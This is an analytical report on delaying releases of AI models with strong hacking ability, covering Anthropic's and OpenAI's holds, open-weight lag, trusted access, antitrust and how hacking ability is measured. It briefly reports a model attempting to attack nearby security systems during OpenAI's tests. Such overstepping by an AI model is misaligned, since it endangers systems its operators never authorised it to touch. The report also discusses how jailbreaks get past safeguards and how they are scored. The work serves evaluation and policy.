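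Ortutay reports that Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of each other and seldom lead Chinese models by more than a year. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that is right, the company loses about twice as much progress in a week's delay as it used to. But a six-week delay loses it less than six weeks' worth, because it can keep improving and selling the models it already has.

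Ortutay reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after they began trading. This is weak evidence that the stock market rewards caution. Nolan notes that rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough against encryption had spread over the weekend, and these may also have moved the price.

### How far measurement caused the delays

| What the company held back | For how long | Reason | Role of measurement |
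|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, from the public | Nine weeks after the announcement, or four months by Amodei's count | Safeguards against hacking were not ready | Anthropic knew of the danger before it announced the hold |
| Astra, from the public | 27 days after the first warning | Possible Critical ability and unfinished safeguards | Started the delay, then ran alongside the work on safeguards |
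| GPT-6.1 Astra, from the public | OpenAI shelved it | Alignment | Hacking ability was not the reason |
| New Anthropic models, from the public | Not stated | Misuse classifiers were not good enough | Found weak safeguards |
| Anthropic's next model, from pretraining | At least six weeks | Security of the weights, and alignment | None, because the model did not exist |

Astra comes closest to a release delayed for measurement, but even there OpenAI had an early answer within days and could act on it because its framework did not require certainty. If it had waited for proof before starting on safeguards, measurement would have added more than three weeks to the delay. A rule that required developers to measure hacking ability before release might therefore delay them only a little, if they prepared for a bad result while they tested. The delay would be much longer if testers had to wait for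 access or for a secure place to work.

By their own accounts, the companies delayed releases mainly because of safeguards, so they need a way to decide when a delay should end. Anthropic told its reassigned engineers what they had to achieve before they could return to their old jobs, but Amodei wrote only that the misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Outsiders cannot derive a specific threshold from that description. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. Evaluators with that access could test the classifiers at the start and end of a delay and publish how much the classifiers had improved.

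## Would delay help rivals or leave defenders worse off?

Anthropic dropped a promise to pause if its models became too dangerous, and six weeks later it announced that it was holding back Mythos Preview. Its reason for dropping the promise was that a company that waits alone may give the lead to a less careful competitor, which is also the best-known objection to delay.

### Pausing alone

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, defined levels of dangerous ability and the protections each level would require. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), no longer contained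 that commitment.

*Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world could end up less safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

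Anthropic did not claim that the danger had shrunk. Chris Painter, policy director at the evaluation group METR, had reviewed a draft of the new policy. He told TIME that the company was going into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were falling behind the models, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026). Senior staff at several leading developers described the same problem in a joint statement in July, citing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

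The argument that delay helps rivals is much stronger against a training pause than against a release delay. A company that stops training falls behind in ability, but one that only delays a release can keep training, so its next model need not arrive any later. It does lose sales and perhaps customers. Because sales help pay for computing power, a long enough delay would also slow its research, though a delay of a few weeks probably would not.

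A delay by one company might also do good, but only if attackers cannot get the same ability elsewhere and someone uses the time to repair software or build safeguards. Once a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker protections, further delay mostly deprives the company's own customers of its model.

Anthropic's new policy contains a version of the first condition. According to Slashdot's extract from TIME's report, the company still intends to delay if it considers itself the leader in AI and believes the risk of catastrophe is significant. Mythos Preview fits those conditions, so Anthropic could drop its pledge in February and hold back a model in April without contradicting itself. The condition's weakness is that the company judges for itself whether it is leading, and in a close race every developer can plausibly say that another is ahead.

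Coordination would remove that excuse. In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

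If every leading company waits, none falls behind the others. The evaluators matter because a company will wait only if it believes its rivals are waiting too. Amodei has committed Anthropic to taking the first step on its own, but the second raises legal problems and the third depends on China.

In November, Amodei also defended acting alone, arguing that good practice spreads. By his own account, when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI held back Astra four months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, though OpenAI's own framework already required safeguards at that level. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* called the norm "fragile" at the time because no outside referee was enforcing it.

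Amodei still considers a complete stop to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Yet Anthropic put off its next training run in November without waiting for anyone else, so its February argument evidently does not rule out a short delay by a company that can spare the time.

### How much time a delay can buy

Even if every American developer agreed to wait, open-weight models would limit how long the wait was useful. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far these models lag behind proprietary ones on an index that combines many benchmarks. For each open-weight model, he measured the time from the day a public proprietary model first reached the same score to the day the open model's weights came out.

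| Open-weight model | Days behind when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

These gaps average 107 days, or about three and a half months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a similar lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that open and closed models can complete. It also cites an average of about four months from the research group Epoch AI.

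Suppose an open-weight equivalent will appear 100 days after a developer could have released its model. If the developer waits 30 days, attackers get the hacking ability 30 days later. If it waits 150 days, they get it only 100 days later, because they can then download the equivalent. For the last 50 days, the delay mostly deprives people who would have used the developer's model lawfully. The same problem arose in the earlier invented example, where fast-moving rivals made even a good test a net loss.

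A 30-day government review would use up almost half of a 64-day lag, but only about a sixth of a 175-day one. Both lags are long enough for measurement but too short for the owners of old software to patch everything.

The real window may be somewhat longer than Raschka's figures, because he counts from the day a proprietary model became public, and companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. This could partly explain why Amodei gives a larger number. He wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Holding a model back may also slow rivals that would train on its answers, since they cannot copy a model they cannot use, but it would not slow rivals that work independently.

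A model's general lag is also an imperfect guide to its lag in hacking ability. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 95 days behind on Raschka's index, but British and American government testers found it well short of the best closed models at writing exploits. Anthropic said in October that another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at that task. On 21 August, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) already discussed GLM-5.3 as a model in use. If it could write exploits that well by then, Anthropic's lead was shorter than the eight months between the first Mythos-class model, in February, and the October statement.

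Cloutier and colleagues also warn against using one fixed set of benchmarks to track the gap over several years, since each benchmark reflects what was hard for models when it was designed. Old tests become too easy and make the models look closer together than they are. A developer planning a delay therefore needs an estimate of how soon others will match the specific ability it is worried about.

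Open-weight developers could lengthen the lag themselves by removing material about cyberattacks from their training data, as Moonshot did before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. That is still far above the 33% scored by Moonshot's previous model.

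A likely explanation is that much of hacking is understanding software, which a model also learns from ordinary programming. Anyone who downloads the weights can also train the model on the material that was filtered out. Filtering of this kind might delay hacking ability by some weeks, but the general rise in model capability soon makes up for the delay.

Defenders can still have time to fix vulnerabilities after a closed model is released. If its safeguards work, the public can use the model but not its hacking ability until an open-weight equivalent appears. A developer with good safeguards therefore gains little by delaying release further. Defenders' deadline is the arrival of the open-weight equivalent, and the earlier they can use the closed model, the more they can fix by then.

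### What defenders lose by waiting

Defenders can't use a withheld model to find and fix flaws in their systems. CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* that attackers will outpace defenders who keep working at human speed. It wants organisations to use frontier models to find their flaws and to strengthen their systems within months.

Delay works worst when the most dangerous attackers do not need the release. By most assessments, according to CSIS, China either already has models with similar hacking abilities or will have them in slightly less than a year. If a hostile state does have one, holding back the American model does not disarm that state and leaves its targets less prepared. Delay works better against criminals, who mostly use what they can buy or download.

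How much defenders lose from a delay depends on what they could have done with the model. CSIS acknowledges that AI's strongest results in defence still come from controlled or pilot settings. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that basic security failings still account for most successful break-ins. A hospital that has not installed last year's patches gains little from a model that finds new flaws. Companies that write widely used software lose much more from a delay, because they can fix newly found flaws for all their customers.

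An organisation that has built a model into its daily work can suffer more from losing it than from waiting a few more weeks for its launch. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States, access to its two most advanced models. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. The harm from such a withdrawal is a reason to look for dangers before launch, even if that delays it.

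Safeguards can also hinder defenders after a model is released, as OpenAI admitted when it restricted Astra. When attackers are rare, even a fairly accurate filter can block mostly legitimate requests. Suppose users send 10,000 requests for help with security, of which 100 are malicious. A filter that stops 90% of the malicious requests and wrongly stops 5% of the others will block 90 malicious requests and 495 legitimate ones, so about 85% of the requests it blocks are legitimate.

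Developers can reduce the damage by checking who their users are and allowing requests from a known security company that they would block from a stranger. A user's identity provides information that the wording of a request cannot. But someone then has to decide who counts as a defender.

### Who gets the model early

The usual response to the objection that delay leaves defenders worse off is to give chosen organisations early access, as in Project Glasswing and Daybreak Blue. CSIS supports such "trusted access programs" if the people who run them also have a way to prioritise flaws and get them fixed.

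This arrangement favours large firms. They get months of protection that smaller competitors lack, and they learn to work with a new model before anyone else can. Small businesses and water utilities have to wait, although they are often the least able to survive an attack.

The best argument for giving large firms access first is that their fixes also protect other people. When the maker of a popular browser fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer. Giving access to fifty such companies could therefore protect far more people than giving it to fifty chosen at random. General release would not help everyone equally either, since a village water company, unlike a large firm, cannot afford specialists to act on what the model finds.

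That defence fails for software that no large firm maintains. Volunteers write much of the free software that other programs depend on, and a utility may run a control system that nobody else uses. CSIS says that some flaws will need custom patches and that the open-source community, small and medium-sized businesses and local utilities are especially vulnerable. It wants Congress to fund their repairs and wants large companies to contribute money and expertise. A specialist with a tested patch would probably help a small organisation more than access to the model would.

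A developer also cannot invite everyone who might benefit, because each new participant is another way for the model to leak, as Mythos Preview did through a vendor. A defensible approach would be to choose participants by how many people depend on the software they maintain, then add those whose failure would endanger lives. The developer would also publish its reasons, because choosing participants privately would let it reward its best customers.

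Defenders outside the United States and China also risk losing access to frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that this access is becoming part of national defence, and that the two countries, which host the leading developers, can withdraw it within days. They recommend that other countries negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models in reserve. If the United States delayed releases and gave early access only to American companies, those countries would have another reason to rely on open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released.

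### Withholding as publicity

A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell also advertises the product's power. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argued that journalists had accepted Anthropic's warnings of catastrophe when the evidence showed steady improvement. An earlier Anthropic model had already found more than 500 exploitable zero-days, and Mythos scored 83.1% on one well-known security benchmark, compared with 66.6% for that model. Newport also cited a security researcher who noted that Mythos's celebrated attack on Firefox worked only with certain common protections turned off.

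Others make the charge more broadly. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, the blogger Rod Trent (2026) calls existential risk Anthropic's marketing department. Woodward and Rogoyski link the alarming announcements to the developers' need to raise enormous sums, and suggest that some of the announcements are "Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt", an old sales tactic.

Some of Newport's evidence supports a different reading. A rise from 66.6% to 83.1% cut the share of tasks the model failed by about half. He also relied on Aisle's experiment with smaller models. A reader replied beneath the essay with a passage from Aisle's report, which said the company had given the models the faulty code directly, often with hints, and described the results as an upper bound on what they could do unaided. Newport was also writing in April, before UK AISI's harder tests showed how far OpenAI's models had advanced.

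A company's motives for calling its model dangerous don't determine whether it is. His advice to discount companies' claims until someone independent has checked them is still sound, and it supports measurement by outsiders.

Investors do not seem to have punished Anthropic for its caution. Nolan reported in Fortune that the company's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after its November announcement. The encryption rumours make that rise harder to interpret, but it does not suggest that delay is ruinous.

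The claim that companies delay releases for publicity is hard to reconcile with the objection that delays help rivals. If withholding a model attracts customers and investors, a company that delays alone loses less than Anthropic feared in February, but if the delay gives rivals the lead, it is an expensive way to advertise. Both claims could be true of delays of different lengths, because an announcement brings attention at once while lost sales add up each week. If so, short delays deserve the most suspicion about motive, and companies are least likely to choose long ones.

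In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) adds that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone Anthropic's stock market listing. Karpf also doubts that evaluators inside a company can do the job of bank supervisors, who have the threat of government penalties behind them. His case does not depend on proving bad faith, since a company can sincerely want to wait and still stop when waiting becomes too expensive.

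### Antitrust law

Competition law treats a company that slows down alone very differently from rivals that agree to slow down together. On 18 September 2026, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They claim that the companies unlawfully agreed to slow development, which would leave subscribers with less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

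The plaintiffs' main evidence is public. Amodei published his first essay on slowing down on 12 September, and the heads of the other developers endorsed his proposals the same day. The plaintiffs also point to the July statement about competitive pressure. For them to win, a court would have to find that the executives had committed themselves to something, because American law forbids competitors to make agreements in restraint of trade but lets them hold and state the same opinion.

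The plaintiffs object to coordinated pacing, which is supposed to answer the objection that delay helps rivals. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to the companies asking Congress, the White House or a government agency for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). So Anthropic's hold on Mythos Preview and OpenAI's on Astra are not the kind of conduct they are complaining about.

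Amodei anticipated the problem and wrote that it would help if the government mediated talks between companies "or at least" enabled them. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies then asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. The administration's term "moat-digging" means trying to keep competitors out. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse".

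It is reasonable to suspect that a slowdown would protect leading AI developers from competition. Leaders who agree to slow down can spend less on outdoing each other, and newcomers may find the leaders' safety standards expensive to meet. But a slowdown that binds only the leaders also gives everyone behind them time to catch up, so it is a poor way to protect their lead. Whether the leaders benefit depends largely on who writes the standards and whom they cover.

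In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether safety agreements between AI companies need special protection (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge something they plan to do. One expert said industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another thought the government should regulate AI developers in advance because their incentives are so poor.

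One answer pointed out that antitrust law could prevent AI developers from agreeing to withhold their models until they are safe. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to accept public safety as a justification for suppressing competition.

Developers probably run less risk if they cooperate on how to measure hacking ability but each set their own release dates. One of the Chamber's experts thought a standard-setting organisation could address safety concerns under existing law. Common tests would let each company see how dangerous its own model was, but would not assure it that rivals would wait for the results. A law requiring every developer to wait could give that assurance without any agreement between them.

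## What exactly should be measured?

Before developers can share a test, they have to agree on what it should measure. "Hacking ability" can mean at least five things, and a model may score high on one and low on another.

| Quantity | What a tester finds out | Release decision it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Ability alone | What the model achieves with tools but no human help | Whether it has crossed a threshold, and whether to publish its weights |
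| Uplift | How much more a person achieves with it than with the best other tools | Whether holding it back would deprive attackers of anything |
| Ability left after safeguards | What users can still get from it | Whether to open it to the public, and what to allow approved defenders |
| Tendency | What harmful actions it takes unasked | Whether it may work unsupervised, including inside the company |
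| Expected harm | How many attacks would follow, and how damaging they would be | Whether a delay is worth its cost |

Astra's results show how far these figures can diverge. Working alone in a laboratory, Astra broke into a hardened browser. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, for users without special access, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that a flaw can be used. For users of Daybreak Blue, the programme for approved defenders, it completed 92%. OpenAI designed these tasks to check whether defenders could do their work, so the 2.4% is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could get by tricking the model.

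A model's hacking ability also doesn't show how likely it is to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol was worse at hacking than Astra, but it tried to attack nearby security systems in OpenAI's tests and Astra never did.

Uplift depends on who is using the model. The Frontier Model Forum notes that companies' thresholds mostly concern people with little skill and seldom cover expert, well-funded groups, which may be able to do the most harm. A model that turns thousands of beginners into competent hackers poses a different danger from one that saves a state's best hackers a month of work, and an average over all users would hide both.

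*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three arguments that a developer can make for a model's safety: the model lacks the ability to do harm, its safeguards prevent harm, or it reliably behaves well. These arguments require measuring the model's ability, safeguards and tendency respectively. Developers have mostly relied on the first argument, which is the simplest, but OpenAI cannot use it for a model that it rates Critical. A developer that publishes a model's weights has little besides the first argument to rely on, because users can remove the safeguards.

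### The Critical threshold, phrase by phrase

A tester would have to make many decisions before scoring any model against OpenAI's Critical threshold. The first of its two conditions requires zero-day exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention".

The threshold gives no number for "many". A tester would have to choose one and also report how many systems the model attacked, since succeeding against five of six systems is different from succeeding against five of 200. Shared code also complicates the count, because one exploit may work against several browsers built on the same engine. OpenAI describes tests by its own experts on a browser and an operating system. Irregular, an outside testing company, reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, with successes against browsers, phones and cloud databases. Those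 86 successes count as "many" on most readings, although Astra failed most of the challenges.

Testers can compare results for "hardened" targets only if they list the protections that were active on each one. Astra first broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that the version it attacked lacked some of the public release's protections. They asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the public release, which took another 12 hours. Irregular saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". Both findings can be true if OpenAI and Irregular defined "hardened" differently.

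OpenAI interpreted "without human intervention" fairly strictly. Its experts could supervise Astra for safety and check its results, but could not offer ideas or steer the research. They supplied the goal, the software's source code and common research tools. They also noticed that the browser version was wrong and told Astra to try the right one, which a strict tester might count as intervention. This correction probably made little difference, because an attacker whose exploit failed could give the same instruction without any expertise. But OpenAI summarized the finding in looser terms than the threshold, describing Astra as working "without a person guiding each step", which would allow a person to guide some steps.

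The exploits also have to be "functional", but the threshold does not specify how often the model must succeed. Suppose it succeeds in 5% of attempts. An attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), while a tester who makes three has an 86% chance of seeing only failures. A usable threshold therefore needs a budget of time, money and attempts that matches what a real attacker could spend.

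The second condition concerns "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets". Somebody has to decide what counts as novel, and a strategy stops being novel once others have used it.

OpenAI could reach a verdict without settling all this because its framework leaves room for judgement. OpenAI also treats any test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, so a model that fails a test may still be over the threshold. Relying on judgement works less well for a regulator, who would have to defend the verdict to a company that disagreed.

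*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) criticises developers for using words such as "meaningful" and strict yes-or-no cut-offs. It notes that some developers have used numbers. The AI company Magic set its threshold at a tenfold cut in the cost of finding zero-days or breaking into critical infrastructure. In 2023, OpenAI proposed treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled the productivity of people doing important hacking tasks, but later dropped the figure. Testers applying such thresholds still need a baseline for cost or productivity before the model was introduced.

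### Linking ability to harm

Solving a capture-the-flag task harms nobody, so testers need a reason to think that a model's success predicts real attacks. A risk model supplies one by naming an attacker, a way of doing harm and a target. In the template that Goemans and colleagues propose, a developer works from the risk model to a test in three steps:

1. Choose the scenarios that demand the least skill, because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.
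2. Turn each scenario into tasks that testers can score, and give evidence that these are good stand-ins for the real work.
3. Test whether the model lets an attacker perform like someone in the next tier of skill. For example, a technical non-expert might match a "cybersecurity apprentice" at finding flaws in critical national infrastructure.

The third step defines uplift more precisely as a rise of at least one tier. The method covers only attacks that somebody has thought of. The template relies on post-release monitoring for new kinds of attack.

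For Astra, OpenAI instead started from the worst outcomes. Its scenarios are a self-spreading exploit in widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system that causes billions of dollars in damage. This approach makes sense for a strong model because evaluators can no longer show that it fails at easy attacks.

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) bases its scenarios on evidence about actual attackers. The Google DeepMind team analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and selected seven representative kinds of attack, including phishing (tricking people with fraudulent messages). They divided attacks into stages, from gathering information about a target to carrying out the attacker's final aim, and looked for bottlenecks, the stages that require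 the most time, money or skill. They think the main danger is that AI will greatly reduce what these stages require.

How much AI lowers the cost of an attack depends on which stage it makes cheaper. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack costs $100,000, including $60,000 to find a flaw and write an exploit and $10,000 to research victims. If AI cuts the cost of researching victims by 90%, the attack still costs $91,000. If it instead cuts the cost of finding the flaw and writing the exploit by 90%, the attack costs $46,000.

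Rodriguez and colleagues propose tracking these costs as economists track inflation, using a basket of typical attacks. For each bottleneck, testers would record how long the model takes, how often it succeeds, how much expertise its user needs and how easily it can repeat the work on other targets. They would combine the results into a "cost differential score". The team also found that testers often neglected stages such as avoiding detection, where models showed significant potential.

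The scores would be rough because, as the team acknowledges, estimates of attackers' costs are subjective. Some of the team's evidence came from misuse of Google's own model, Gemini, so the basket may under-represent attackers who prefer other tools.

Attackers may not use a model even if it makes an attack much cheaper. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) point out in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that risk analysts identify a hazard, then estimate how often it will occur and how much damage it will do. A test of ability identifies the hazard and helps estimate its frequency, since attackers are more likely to adopt a tool that works reliably. Adoption also depends on whether the tool saves money, lets attackers reach more victims, requires little skill and avoids detection. The damage depends on who adopts the tool and what they want.

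Language models write convincing phishing emails, but the FBI recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. A monitoring group saw a sudden drop that year, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away domain names. Apparently, the difficulty of writing emails had not been holding phishers back. The researcher Cormac Herley has argued that scammers write unconvincing emails on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If that is right, a test of how fluently a model writes measures the wrong skill.

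Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledged that attackers might just be slow to adopt AI. In late 2026, British officials reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks, which is a reason to take that possibility seriously. Low past use is weak evidence of low risk. But many of the attackers behind this rise used cheap models with software that automated the work, which fits the claim that cost and convenience matter as much as ability.

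Jackson and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, want to use a Bayesian network to combine ability, adoption and damage in one calculation. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node stands for something uncertain, such as the quality of a model's phishing emails, and each arrow shows that one node affects the probabilities of another. New evidence about one node also changes the probabilities of connected nodes.

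A very small network shows how this works. In the earlier invented example, 20% of models were dangerous, and the good test flagged 80% of those and 10% of the rest. The probability that a flagged model is dangerous is then 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.08), or 67%. If the chance of a serious attack within a year of release is 15% for a dangerous model and 3% for any other, the risk from releasing the flagged model is 0.67 × 15% + 0.33 × 3%, or about 11%.

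If defenders patch enough systems to cut the 15% to 8%, the risk falls to about 6%. A developer with a 10% risk limit would hold the model back before the patching and release it afterward, although the model and its test result are the same.

The numbers are hard to find. Jackson and colleagues would use experts' estimates where data are scarce. They illustrate the method with phishing but don't propose a definitive threshold. Goemans and colleagues stated their threshold in words because they thought a number would suggest more rigour than anyone could yet achieve. The final percentage deserves little trust, but writing down the estimates is still useful because a critic can change one and see whether the decision changes. In the example, the decision depends heavily on the 15%, which no test of hacking ability can provide by itself.

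### The model and its scaffold

Testers usually attribute a score to the model, but they run the model inside a scaffold, which may provide some of the ability. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) measured how misleading this can be in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*. A system built around a small model found all 9 of the flaws that the researchers had planted in a program. Without the system's hand-built parts, the same model found none that the researchers could confirm by crashing the program, though it pointed to the right line of code for two.

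The scaffold therefore accounted for nearly all of the 9 out of 9. Treating that score as the model's own would greatly overstate what the model could do alone. The result comes from one small model and one program, and the researchers had refined the scaffold against those same nine flaws, so the perfect score doesn't show how well the system would do on other software. The gap between the two scores is more informative, because refining the scaffold could not help the model once the hand-built parts were removed.

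Scaffolds matter for stronger models too. Riegler and colleagues cite a comparison in which the same model passed between 20% and 80% of 89 computer tasks, depending on the scaffold. But Astra found its zero-days with OpenAI's standard coding scaffold and common research tools, which suggests a very capable model needs less specialised help.

A developer deciding on a release needs to know what the whole system can do and how much of that the new model adds. Running an older public model in the same scaffold would help to measure the new model's contribution. If the older model does nearly as well, holding back the new one will achieve little.

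### Scoring what a jailbreak adds

Tests of safeguards can also exaggerate danger. Riegler and colleagues made 225 attempts to jailbreak each of two older models, which means prompting them in a way that gets past their safeguards. Another AI model judged the answers. It counted 40% of the attempts on Claude Sonnet 4 as successes, but one of the researchers read those answers and found no usable harmful help in any of them. For GPT-4o, the AI judge's figure was 61% and the researcher's was 46%.

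A buyer who rejected any model with a jailbreak rate above 30% would have rejected both models and missed the difference between them. Only one person read the answers, so the exact rates are uncertain, but three automated graders using a published scoring guide also rated GPT-4o much worse.

After the US government suspended two of its models in June over a reported jailbreak, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which rates a jailbreak by what it gives an attacker. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Assessors score four things:

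- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- **Breadth:** how many kinds of target or task it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn of it.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets the lowest rating, CJS-0, however easy it is to find. Otherwise, assessors add the four scores to get a level up to CJS-4. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors can raise the level, for instance if a narrow jailbreak has exposed one devastating flaw in widely used software, but they cannot lower it.

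Anthropic illustrates the baseline with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because the flaw is public and every scanner detects it.

This moving baseline suits a decision about a single jailbreak or release, where the question is whether attackers would gain something they lack. It is less suitable for judging the industry as a whole. If each new model is only slightly better than the last public one, each release adds little, but attackers' total ability keeps growing. Jackson and colleagues warn that comparing new models only with earlier ones can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal.

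A fixed baseline avoids that problem. When OpenAI decides which dangers to track, it considers whether people could have caused the same harm with older tools, such as those available in 2021. But a fixed baseline would eventually flag almost every model, including many whose help attackers could easily get elsewhere.

OpenAI's framework also allows a moving baseline. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Without that last condition, two companies using each other as a baseline could keep relaxing their safeguards in turn.

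## What tests exist, and what have they found?

Most published hacking tests measure only ability. Testers switch off a model's safeguards where they can, give the model tools and a goal, and count its successes. The narrowest tests are exam questions about security, and the most realistic are attacks on current browsers and phones. Testers keep using the narrow tests because they are cheaper to run and easier to score.

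### Exam questions and capture-the-flag tasks

In a knowledge test, the model answers questions about security. A high score shows that the model has learned the subject, but it is poor evidence that the model can break into a system. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), which combines knowledge questions and practical exercises for a total of more than 10,000 items, reports that knowing about security did not imply being able to attack or defend.

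UK AISI began tracking hacking ability in 2023 by questioning models in chat, then moved on to capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag, to prove that it has exploited a weakness. The institute sorts its tasks into four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview succeeded on expert tasks 73% of the time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the same model reports a perfect score on 35 tasks from Cybench, a public collection of hacking competition problems.

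Such scores show that a model has the separate skills an attacker needs, but a real intrusion links dozens of steps across many machines and can take people weeks. The tests also guarantee that someone has left a flaw to find, and a real attacker has no such guarantee.

### How fast ability doubles

UK AISI also uses these narrow tasks to estimate how fast hacking ability is growing. It assigns each task the time a human expert would need, and timed experts on more than a third of them. It uses a model's results to calculate the model's time horizon, the length of task it would complete 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

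In November 2025, the institute estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Over a year, the horizon would grow about 2.8-fold at the slower rate and 5.9-fold at the faster one. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did better than even the faster trend predicted, and the institute could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a new trend. METR's tests of general software work imply a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, so the rapid growth is not limited to the institute's tasks.

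The institute was already running out of difficult tasks. Its longest took 12 hours, only six took eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. The institute limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes, so that it can compare models over the years. This understates what the newest models can do. Without the limit, they succeed so often that the institute cannot calculate a horizon.

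A doubling time is still useful for planning. If the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a test whose hardest tasks are four times too long for today's models will last only about nine months.

### Exploit benchmarks

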